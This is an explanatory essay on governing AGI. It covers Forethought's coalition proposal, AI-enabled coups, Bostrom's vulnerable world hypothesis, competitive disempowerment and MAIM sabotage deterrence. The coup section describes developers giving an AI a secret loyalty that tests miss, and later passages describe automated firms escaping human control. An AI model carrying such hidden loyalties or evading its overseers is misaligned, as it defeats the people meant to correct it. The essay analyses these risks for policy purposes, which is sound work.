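A United Nations project with such a monopoly would be more legitimate than a coalition of rich democracies and more likely to include China, and including China might prevent a race. Forethought considers a UN project less feasible and worries that it would give authoritarian governments more influence and could become deadlocked in the Security Council. Deadlock could be dangerous in an intelligence explosion, when the project might have only weeks to decide whether to continue. But if a coalition excludes China and China can build AGI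 itself, China does not have to wait for the coalition's decisions.

A project run by the US government alone would avoid bureaucracy and have fewer people who could leak its secrets. It would also put a possible world government under one president. Regulated companies would probably innovate more, and having several of them would spread power more widely than any single project could. Investors around the world could buy shares in them, but dividends and influence over a board would not protect those investors from a company with more power than the government regulating it.

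Forethought tentatively prefers the democratic coalition to each of these alternatives, though it worries about slow decisions and concentrated power. Its earlier study of Intelsat left open whether a joint project was desirable. Both positions are reasonable. If an intelligence explosion would produce one dominant project anyway, it is better for several governments to control it. But if close competition would prevent any project from dominating, merging the competitors could itself create a dominant project, which is the danger the coalition is meant to manage.

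### A coup from inside the project

Joint ownership would not stop a small group inside the project from taking power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only them. An AI system's developers could give it a secret loyalty that security tests would not detect. A few insiders could have exclusive access to very strong abilities in hacking, planning and weapons design.

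These methods remove an old check on tyranny. A dictator has always needed many people to carry out orders, and a coup may fail when soldiers refuse to fire. If machines do the soldiers' work, that refusal no longer matters. This warning is based on reasoning about future systems, since no AI system has yet taken over a country for anyone. But Forethought's argument begins with control over whom the AGI obeys, and that same control would also make a coup possible.

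A company's chief executive could be the first to benefit from AGI. If the AGI obeys that person, autocracy is likely. If it obeys the board, the chief executive might still outwit the directors, make a deal with them or start ignoring them. Even a board that kept control would answer to large shareholders, who are a small part of society. Company law has never had to restrain anyone with that much political power.

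The draft treaty addresses part of this danger by requiring members to limit what the AI may be loyal to, and it suggests forbidding loyalty to any single country or person. But a company would train the AI under contract, and its engineers would know far more about the system than the governments that had voted on its values. Several teams of inspectors, working for different members and with access to the training process, would have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Giving more than one government access to the strongest models would also make it harder for one faction to use them in secret, although extra copies would make theft easier.

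### Theft and attack from outside

A project that might become a world government gives everyone outside it a reason to stop it. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. The danger increases with the project's chances of success, because governments that expect to lose their independence when it finishes have little to gain by waiting.

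A rival could change the balance of power more easily by theft than by attack. If it were seven months behind, it could close the gap in a day by copying the latest weights, provided it had enough chips to run them. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multinational project could stop its technology from spreading, and thought this might be enough to make the project undesirable. Nine governments offer more targets for spies than one. But a country inside the project has less reason to steal from it, and some spread of technology would reduce the danger that one group rules everyone.

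Forethought proposes sharing the benefits with non-member countries that stay below the training limit and do not attack members. These countries would receive part of the reserved 10% of equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. They would also get cheap access to some models, the right to trade in products made with AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose access to all AI-related trade.

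For a small country with no chance of building AGI, this is probably a better offer than it would get from a purely American project. But China has its own AI industry to give up. It could buy equity, but even if it bought the entire 23%, the nine founders would still have 67% of the votes, enough to pass a major decision without it. China would have to trade a programme that might one day protect it for a minority vote and a promise to respect its sovereignty, and it could not enforce that promise once the project had succeeded.

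## Two arguments that a world without a singleton cannot last

Two arguments suggest that today's world of many powers with no authority above them will not last, though a government that distrusts every plan for a single authority may prefer it. The first is that somebody will eventually invent something that devastates civilisation unless policing and global government become far stronger than they are now. The second is that even if civilisation survives, competition will gradually turn it into something that almost nobody would have chosen. Both arguments apply to AGI but do not depend on it.

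### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. If somebody does, people will not be able to put it back, because they cannot un-invent things.

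His main example is the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the idea further. If the government had closed the physics departments, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot, which Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario.

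The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
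- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. Still, civilisation could recover from losing 15% of its people, but might never recover from a bad singleton. The low threshold therefore makes a permanent and risky remedy harder to justify, even though it makes the hypothesis easier to accept.

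Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

### How a technology could devastate the world

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
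| Type 2a: powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | "Safe first strike": the side that attacks first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation | Global governance |
| Type 2b: a great many people each gain by doing slight damage | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | More caution by everyone able to use the technology |

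The danger from individuals and small groups depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one successful group would be enough.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, sane leaders could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because the other could not find all its missile submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each government would then have feared being destroyed if it waited, and both might have rushed to attack first.

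Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in the same category. A developer in the lead might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Closer surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this and might even make matters worse. The danger would come from the most powerful companies and governments, and he points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very effective at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

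Accidents support the case for a singleton least well. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. A similar error about an experiment that could destroy the planet would be fatal however well governments cooperated. A single authority that mistakenly believed a technology was safe might even introduce it everywhere, since there would be no independent, more cautious country to hold back.

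### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

A world might survive even if it could discover what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. It could restrict technological development, change people's motives, improve policing enough to stop almost any forbidden act, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two offer only limited protection.

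Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Governments and researchers could instead delay the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom recommends and calls differential technological development. But if destruction is still easier than protection once both kinds of technology are fully developed, this approach only delays the danger.

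Changing motives would do surprisingly little about attacks by individuals. Suppose that devastation requires some minimum number of willing attackers, and that this number is equally likely to fall within any of *k* successive powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance that there are enough of them by about

log₁₀ 2 ÷ *k* ≈ 0.3 ÷ *k*

The reduction in risk is 10 percentage points if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and 5 points if it covers six, in line with Bostrom's suggestion that the risk would fall by 5% or 10%. Changing motives would work better on a handful of governments. If two nuclear rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, the possibility that one could safely strike first would be much less alarming.

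That leaves policing and global governance, and some technologies would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to watch for such people. A state that refused because it valued privacy would endanger everyone else, and Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Only an authority with power over states could make it comply.

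This authority could leave states alone except where a failure to cooperate would devastate civilisation. Bostrom also allows that, as far as this argument goes, one superpower would be enough if it was dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. But an institution that can reliably stop a nuclear-armed state from doing what the state thinks it must do to survive could probably stop it from doing almost anything else. So even with a narrow mandate, the authority would need power close to that of a singleton.

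He also doubts that governments can wait until they see the danger. Everyone understood the threat of nuclear weapons, yet governments spent well over $10 trillion on them and, after decades of effort, have agreed only to limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol curbed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That agreement shows that states can solve a global problem without a world government, but it did not require any of them to give up a weapon.

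### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and AI systems monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

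He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. At that price, he thinks the system could pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumption, and he claims only that falling prices for cameras, data storage and computing might soon make global monitoring affordable.

Whether it could be reliable enough is a harder question. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Suppose that each of the 8,000 makes one attempt and the system stops 99.9% of them. Eight would succeed. If each destroyed a city, the result would be horrific, but civilisation would continue. If any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions, the system would have failed completely.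 The chance that all 8,000 fail is

(1 − *m*)⁸⁰⁰⁰

where *m* is the share of attempts that the system misses. To make this chance even 50%, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 11,500. The Panopticon would therefore be least dependable against the kind of weapon that gives the best reason to build it.

Bostrom thinks a surveillance system might have to exist before anyone knew of a specific threat. A blogger could explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to respond, whereas the system would take many years to build. Governments could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which would carry its own risk even if nobody intended to use those powers.

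### Whether destruction is getting easier

The hypothesis has less evidence than its vivid examples suggest. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson notes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means, but he says he has not seen a data series that shows this trend for any of them. He also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that very unlikely, extreme scenarios may be a poor guide to policy.

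Hanson's first point is good evidence against a steady rise in the danger. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, the kind the urn represents, because no trend would have revealed it in advance. For the same reason, Bostrom can offer little evidence of how likely a black ball is, and the case for permanent surveillance depends heavily on that likelihood. Bostrom agrees that the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

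Critics sometimes attribute a broader claim to Bostrom. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only for certain black balls, such as a pathogen that one person could use to kill billions. The reader is right about specific dangers, but Bostrom also says that a general ability to withstand any black ball would require far stronger policing and global governance.

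### How farming spread

Assadi's argument does not require a catastrophe. He uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He thinks this has happened before, when farming replaced hunting and gathering.

Farming produced more food from the same land, so it supported larger populations. As farmers grew in number, they fought hunter-gatherers for territory and tended to win. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it for humanity. A band that preferred foraging could not continue for long once its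 neighbours farmed.

An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad. Farming made today's societies possible, and most people alive today are richer and live longer than nearly everyone before them. Competition also doesn't always produce an evolutionary future. People set up markets and elections deliberately, and a compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied is still a choice.

Competition could determine the future permanently in two ways. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices might remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what decision-makers want, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would choose differently from the people before them. Assadi's example is a world run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The best workers would multiply, and traits that did not help them work might disappear.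 In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, the minds would lose consciousness because it had no economic use.

This argument seems to conflict with modern life, because countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage and still survive. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. People today live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate slightly less efficient institutions. If growth and technological change ended, competition might again eliminate them.

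His reply defends the argument as a claim about the very long run but makes it less urgent. A government can learn little about the arrival of AGI from a danger that appears only after technology has stopped advancing.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Other writers think AI could make competition dangerous much sooner. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies automating first their management and then their production. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and work too fast for their human directors to follow or control. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. This can happen without any single machine rebelling or seizing power. Correcting one system doesn't stop the process, because a company that slows down to be careful loses business to a less careful competitor.

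*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry from companies to culture and government. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and people will gradually lose the influence that came from being needed. Losing influence in one area would also weaken it in others. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted to restrain those companies.

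This would be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense if almost no one would have chosen it. It would also be worse than the spread of farming in one respect, because a hunter-gatherer could survive by becoming a farmer, but people may have no comparable way to join the winning side.

A singleton would solve only part of this problem. It could end the pressure on each state to automate faster than its rivals, but a world government that used AI to collect taxes, run the economy and staff the police would also have little need for its citizens. People could slowly lose their influence over it, even without competition between states or a coup.

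### Three ways out, and the odds that all are missing

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants in the long run. Independent powers could do the same by agreement if they coordinated strongly. If defence had a strong and lasting advantage over attack, communities could ignore their competitors and live as they liked.

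His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place, and each fisher moved along by one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which shows that independent actors can manage a shared resource without a government forcing them to. But the fishers could see who was in the wrong spot, while a government may be unable to see what another country's laboratories are doing.

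States would also need a way to bind themselves to their promises. Assadi discusses a proposal that they deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke a treaty. Another idea is for rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce an agreement automatically, but each side would have to trust the machines. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless, but it could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for weapons it had not dismantled.

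As an example of defence, Assadi points to the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers. Distance protected their way of life until farming peoples could cross the sea to reach them. New defensive technologies might one day give similar protection to communities that aren't surrounded by ocean.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability has a lower bound:

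P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not put numbers into the formula. Suppose, as an illustration, that each condition has a 0.7 chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%. With 0.5 in each place it is about 13%, and with 0.9 it is about 73%. To bring it below 1% with equal chances, each condition would need a probability of roughly 78% or more. This is Assadi's main point. Someone who dismisses the possibility of an evolutionary future has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

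The bound assumes that humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there were a 20% chance of either, the figure would fall from 34% to 27%. It also assumes that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could, but he has not ruled it out. If humanity had a 50% chance of choosing its future without any of the three, the figure would fall from 34% to 17%. The true probability could also be higher than the bound, because a world government might do nothing about competition or might eventually break up. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

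In this calculation, world government counts no more than coordination or a defensive advantage. Raising the chance of any one of the three from 0.3 to 0.4 would lower the bound from 34% to 29%. A supporter of world government would therefore have to show that it is easier to bring about than the other two or does less harm.

### A tyranny with no outside

In a passage from his chapter on "the totalitarian threat", reproduced by Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He admits that the figure involves guesswork. It also covers futures in which no world government forms, so the risk must be higher if one does. If the chance of a world government were 25%, for example, his estimate would imply a 20% chance that it would become a lasting tyranny. Caplan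 warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for something worse.

Past totalitarian regimes offer some comfort, because they did not last. In highlights from the chapter, published by Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. But both countries had neighbours to compare themselves with and learn from. In a passage Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that a global totalitarian state would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without falling behind. Stagnation might even help its rulers, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes would threaten the regime.

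Hanson worries about a competent world government. He expects one built on existing forms of rule to be incompetent, unpopular and probably short-lived. His concern in *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, is one run by "futarchy", a system he invented in which people choose the goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goal was to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might be very effective at preventing rivals. Its culture could slowly drift towards habits that did not sustain the population, and humanity would shrink "comfortably toward extinction".

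Hanson gives a historical reason for this in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, another Overcoming Bias post. He suggests that weak government may be a big reason why past societies competed so much, and that competition kept their cultures adapted to survival. Stronger government would remove some of that pressure to adapt. But he also says he knows of no more promising remedy for cultural drift than competent government, if people give it the right goals.

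Hanson and Assadi agree that competition shapes societies, but Hanson fears that it will stop eliminating habits that lead to decline, while Assadi fears that it will eliminate things people value. Both could be right, since the habits that help a society survive overlap only partly with those that make it worth living in. A world government would have to suppress some kinds of competition and preserve others, without any rival whose results could reveal its mistakes.

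Decay might eventually bring down a global tyranny, which would make Caplan's thousand-year regime less likely. But a state with no enemies can decline for a long time before it collapses, and its subjects would live through the decline.

### Correcting an authority nobody can challenge

Any government makes mistakes, so people need a way to correct it. Legislatures can safely give power to central banks and courts because they can monitor them and take the power back. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* asks whether this would still work if the authority were a superintelligent system. It would understand its overseers far better than they understood it, and people might be unable to tell whether its reasons were good or whether it treated them fairly.

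The paper tests such a system against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it, and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, for example by limiting the system's mandate. The two harder failures are that citizens could not follow the public justification for the system's decisions and would remain under its domination. The paper takes the idea of domination from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Safeguards that normally work separately would also begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to see what the authority is doing.

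A world government run by people would avoid some of these problems, since its citizens would be as clever as its officials. But under Bostrom's surveillance scheme, officials could see almost everything citizens did. A movement to change the government would have to organise while being watched, and its leaders would have no foreign country to flee to.

### What the defenders reply

Bostrom accepts most of this. He says that effective social control could protect despots from rebellion, that surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government. His paper does not conclude that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

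One of his replies is to design surveillance so that it is harder to abuse. Under what he calls "structured transparency", the system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed. This would be better than a system that one leader could switch on. But the parties would have to remain independent, and it is hard to see who could guarantee that under a government that has no equal. The safeguard would work best while there were still several powers, but that is also when it would be hardest to get them all to accept the system.

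He also argues that a careful project might reduce the risk of tyranny. If governments built a surveillance system with safeguards in calm times, they might avoid building a much worse one in a panic after losing several cities. This is plausible if a crisis would otherwise lead to universal surveillance, but if it would not, the careful project would create a new danger. Bostrom quotes a warning by Sanchez that a government could use home cameras lawfully for many years before people who would abuse the cameras gained control of them.

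Bostrom's remaining reply is that protection against mass destruction might be worth some added risk of totalitarianism. That could be true, but it depends on how the two probabilities compare, and he estimates neither. Caplan's 5% doesn't settle the comparison because there is no similar figure for the chance of drawing a black ball.

### How much each argument proves

Bostrom's argument shows only that if mass destruction becomes cheap and defence remains weak, the present world order cannot last without much stronger policing, much stronger global governance or both. The danger would last until people developed an affordable defence, and would be permanent only if none was possible. For some black balls, separate states could do all the necessary policing, and would need an authority above them only if one of them refused. For others, limited measures might be enough. Bostrom recommends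 starting with these, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

Assadi's argument establishes that competition will probably determine the future if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage. It does not prove that this outcome would be bad, and either strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent it without a world government. Assadi suggests that encouraging coordination among several powers may be more promising than pursuing a world government, which would increase the risk of global tyranny.

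## Rival states that deter each other from building superintelligence first

States can also restrain one another by threat, without a treaty or a higher authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power threatens to sabotage any project that looks likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. A government that expects others to wreck its project before completion has little reason to start one.

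If MAIM worked, it would keep the world multipolar by blocking everyone from the fastest route to a singleton. China would have much the same reason to sabotage Forethought's coalition of nine democracies as to sabotage a purely American project, since either could gain irreversible power over China.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), separates two claims in the proposal. The first is a forecast that great powers will deter each other this way whether or not anyone recommends it. A reader can accept that forecast and still reject the second claim, which is that governments should try to make the standoff more stable because the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage.

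For the threat to work, a state must be able to see its rival's project, recognise when it is becoming dangerous, stop it, and keep the response limited enough to avoid a general war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states can already stop a project, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

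The other three requirements are harder to meet, and the proposal includes measures to help with them. States would agree on a ladder of responses that starts small, discuss which activities they would not tolerate, and open their projects to inspection. They would also avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals saw this as preparation to break out.

### The reverse of nuclear deterrence

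The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. Under nuclear deterrence, a state uses its weapons only after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has attacked anyone, to keep that rival from gaining a lead. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

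The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr thinks this difference is fatal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. Wildeford and Delaney raise narrower objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubt the parallel partly because a state may not know who sabotaged it, and so whom to punish.

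Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known culprit, because sabotage ruins a training run no matter who commits it. That is true of a single project. But a government that cannot identify its attacker may blame the wrong country, and it learns less about whose limits it has crossed. Anonymous sabotage is also hard to deter, which makes it more believable that states will sabotage rivals' projects but makes the resulting standoff less stable.

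Judging when to act is also harder under MAIM, because a government has to act on an estimate of what a rival's research will produce in a few months. A nuclear power can wait until an attack has happened, or at least until radar shows missiles in the air.

### Why a promise would not be enough

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use superintelligence against them. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for example. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before it became dominant that would bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. As a partial remedy, he suggests writing into the AI's specification that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor that lacks the same rule. He doubts that the United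 States would accept such a strict limit.

This is the commitment problem that the treaty plans also faced. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used it to explain why governments sometimes fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would be better off with a deal.

A two-period example shows how. Two states divide something worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence. One of them is in decline. By fighting now it would win a share *p* and keep that share in both periods, but the war would cost it *c* in each. If *d* is the weight it gives to the second period, fighting now is worth

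(*p* − *c*) + *d*(*p* − *c*)

If it waits, the share it could win by fighting falls by *D*. In the second period its rival will then offer only *p* − *D* − *c*, which is what the declining state could get from a war at that point. The rival may have promised more, but nobody can make it pay. In the first period the most it can offer is everything, which is worth 1. So the best possible peace is worth

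1 + *d*(*p* − *D* − *c*)

The state prefers war when the first expression is larger than the second. The term *d*(*p* − *c*) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

*dD* > 1 − *p* + *c*

If *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the state fights if it expects its share to fall by more than 0.4. If it expects a fall of 0.5, war is worth 1.2 and the best peace is worth 1.1. If it expects a fall of 0.3, the rival can keep the peace by offering 0.9 now and 0.3 later.

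The war in the first case is wasteful. If the rival faces the same costs, both states would do better to avoid war and split everything in both periods, with 0.65 going to the declining state and 0.35 to the rival. But in the second period the rival could cut the declining state's share to 0.1, and the declining state could do no better by fighting then. The declining state knows this in advance, so it fights in the first period.

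The formula applies as long as *p* − *D* − *c* is not negative. A state that would have nothing left to fight with can expect nothing in the second period, so the best peace is worth only 1 to it.

### What a fast intelligence explosion changes

The speed of the decline matters because a rising state can compensate its rival only a little at a time. The same condition holds over a longer run of years if *d* is the combined weight of all the later years. Suppose the later years together count ten times as much as the present one. With *p* and *c* as before, the declining state fights if it expects to lose more than 0.04 in the coming year. If its share will fall by 0.5 over twenty years, it loses 0.025 a year, and its rival can offer enough each year to prevent war. If the same fall takes two years, it loses 0.25 a year, and no offer is large enough.

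An intelligence explosion could be much faster than that. In the earlier example of weekly doubling, the leader's advantage grew from 1.3-fold to 128-fold in seven weeks. If states won shares in proportion to their capability, a crude assumption, the trailing state's share would fall from 43% to less than 1%. The leader would have only seven weeks to make a generous offer, while the trailing state would be giving up its position permanently. Because the present is so short, *d* is very large, so a fast explosion increases both terms on the left of the inequality.

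The weaker the trailing state is, the less reason it has to fight. With a share of 0.43 and the same costs, it would prefer war to losing everything only if the future mattered to it at least twice as much as the present. That condition is easy to meet when the present lasts seven weeks. But a state with a 5% chance of winning anything would not fight, because the war would cost more than it could expect to gain.

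A cost of 0.1 is also far too low for a war between nuclear powers. If *c* is larger than *p*, fighting is worse than getting nothing, however steep the coming decline. So the model gives little reason to expect China to start a nuclear war over an American lead. It gives more reason to expect sabotage, which might prevent the decline at a small fraction of the cost. The cost stays small only if the other side doesn't hit back hard, which is why MAIM depends so heavily on keeping the response limited.

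### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

How much a trailing state could lose depends on whether a rival's superintelligence would neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. They worry more about how fast a state with superhuman scientists could invent and field new weapons than about any one weapon.

Fearon disagrees in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI would not make possible a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such an operation realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. Even a country with a huge economic and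 military lead would not dare to invade. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and help hostile actors turn societies against themselves.

If he is right, *D* has an upper limit, and a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would keep its independence even if its influence shrank considerably. The argument is persuasive for the first years of superintelligence, because a plan to disable every warhead has to work the first time. It is weaker for a later period in which one side has had a decade of machine-run research and the other none.

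But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. Fearon's reassurance therefore prevents war only to the extent that Washington and Beijing believe it.

According to Mazarr, American officials currently assume that they are ahead and will remain so, while most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This makes a preventive attack unlikely in the near term. It also weakens the claim that MAIM is already emerging, since a government that doesn't see defeat approaching has no reason to threaten sabotage.

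Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors skip safety work. He expects AI to handle most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. The two have different causes of conflict in mind. Openness would reduce wars that begin with a misjudgement, but it would not help a state that correctly sees it is about to lose its bargaining power, and a faster race would be worse for that state.

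### Where to draw the line

A threat restrains people only if they know what will trigger it. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI with no people involved, whereas in today's research AI assists people.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by MIRI, tests the proposal against seven conditions drawn from the study of deterrence. Three concern the line that a state must not cross. It must be impossible to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Two concern the threat, which other states must be believed both able and willing to carry out. The last two require that the punishment outweigh the gain and that the target care about the harm it would suffer. The essay appeared in a series that presents its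 authors' own views, not MIRI's official position.

The essay argues that the line is MAIM's greatest weakness. Once AI systems can run all of AI research, little time may remain to stop them. A developer could also hand over slightly more of the research each month, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Moving the line earlier, to the abilities that make automated research possible, is difficult because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Even its developers cannot predict exactly how good a model will be, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

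There is also a circularity in the original proposal, which suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. A state can't carry out that threat until it knows a rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to find out. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but other governments have good reason to resist blackmail.

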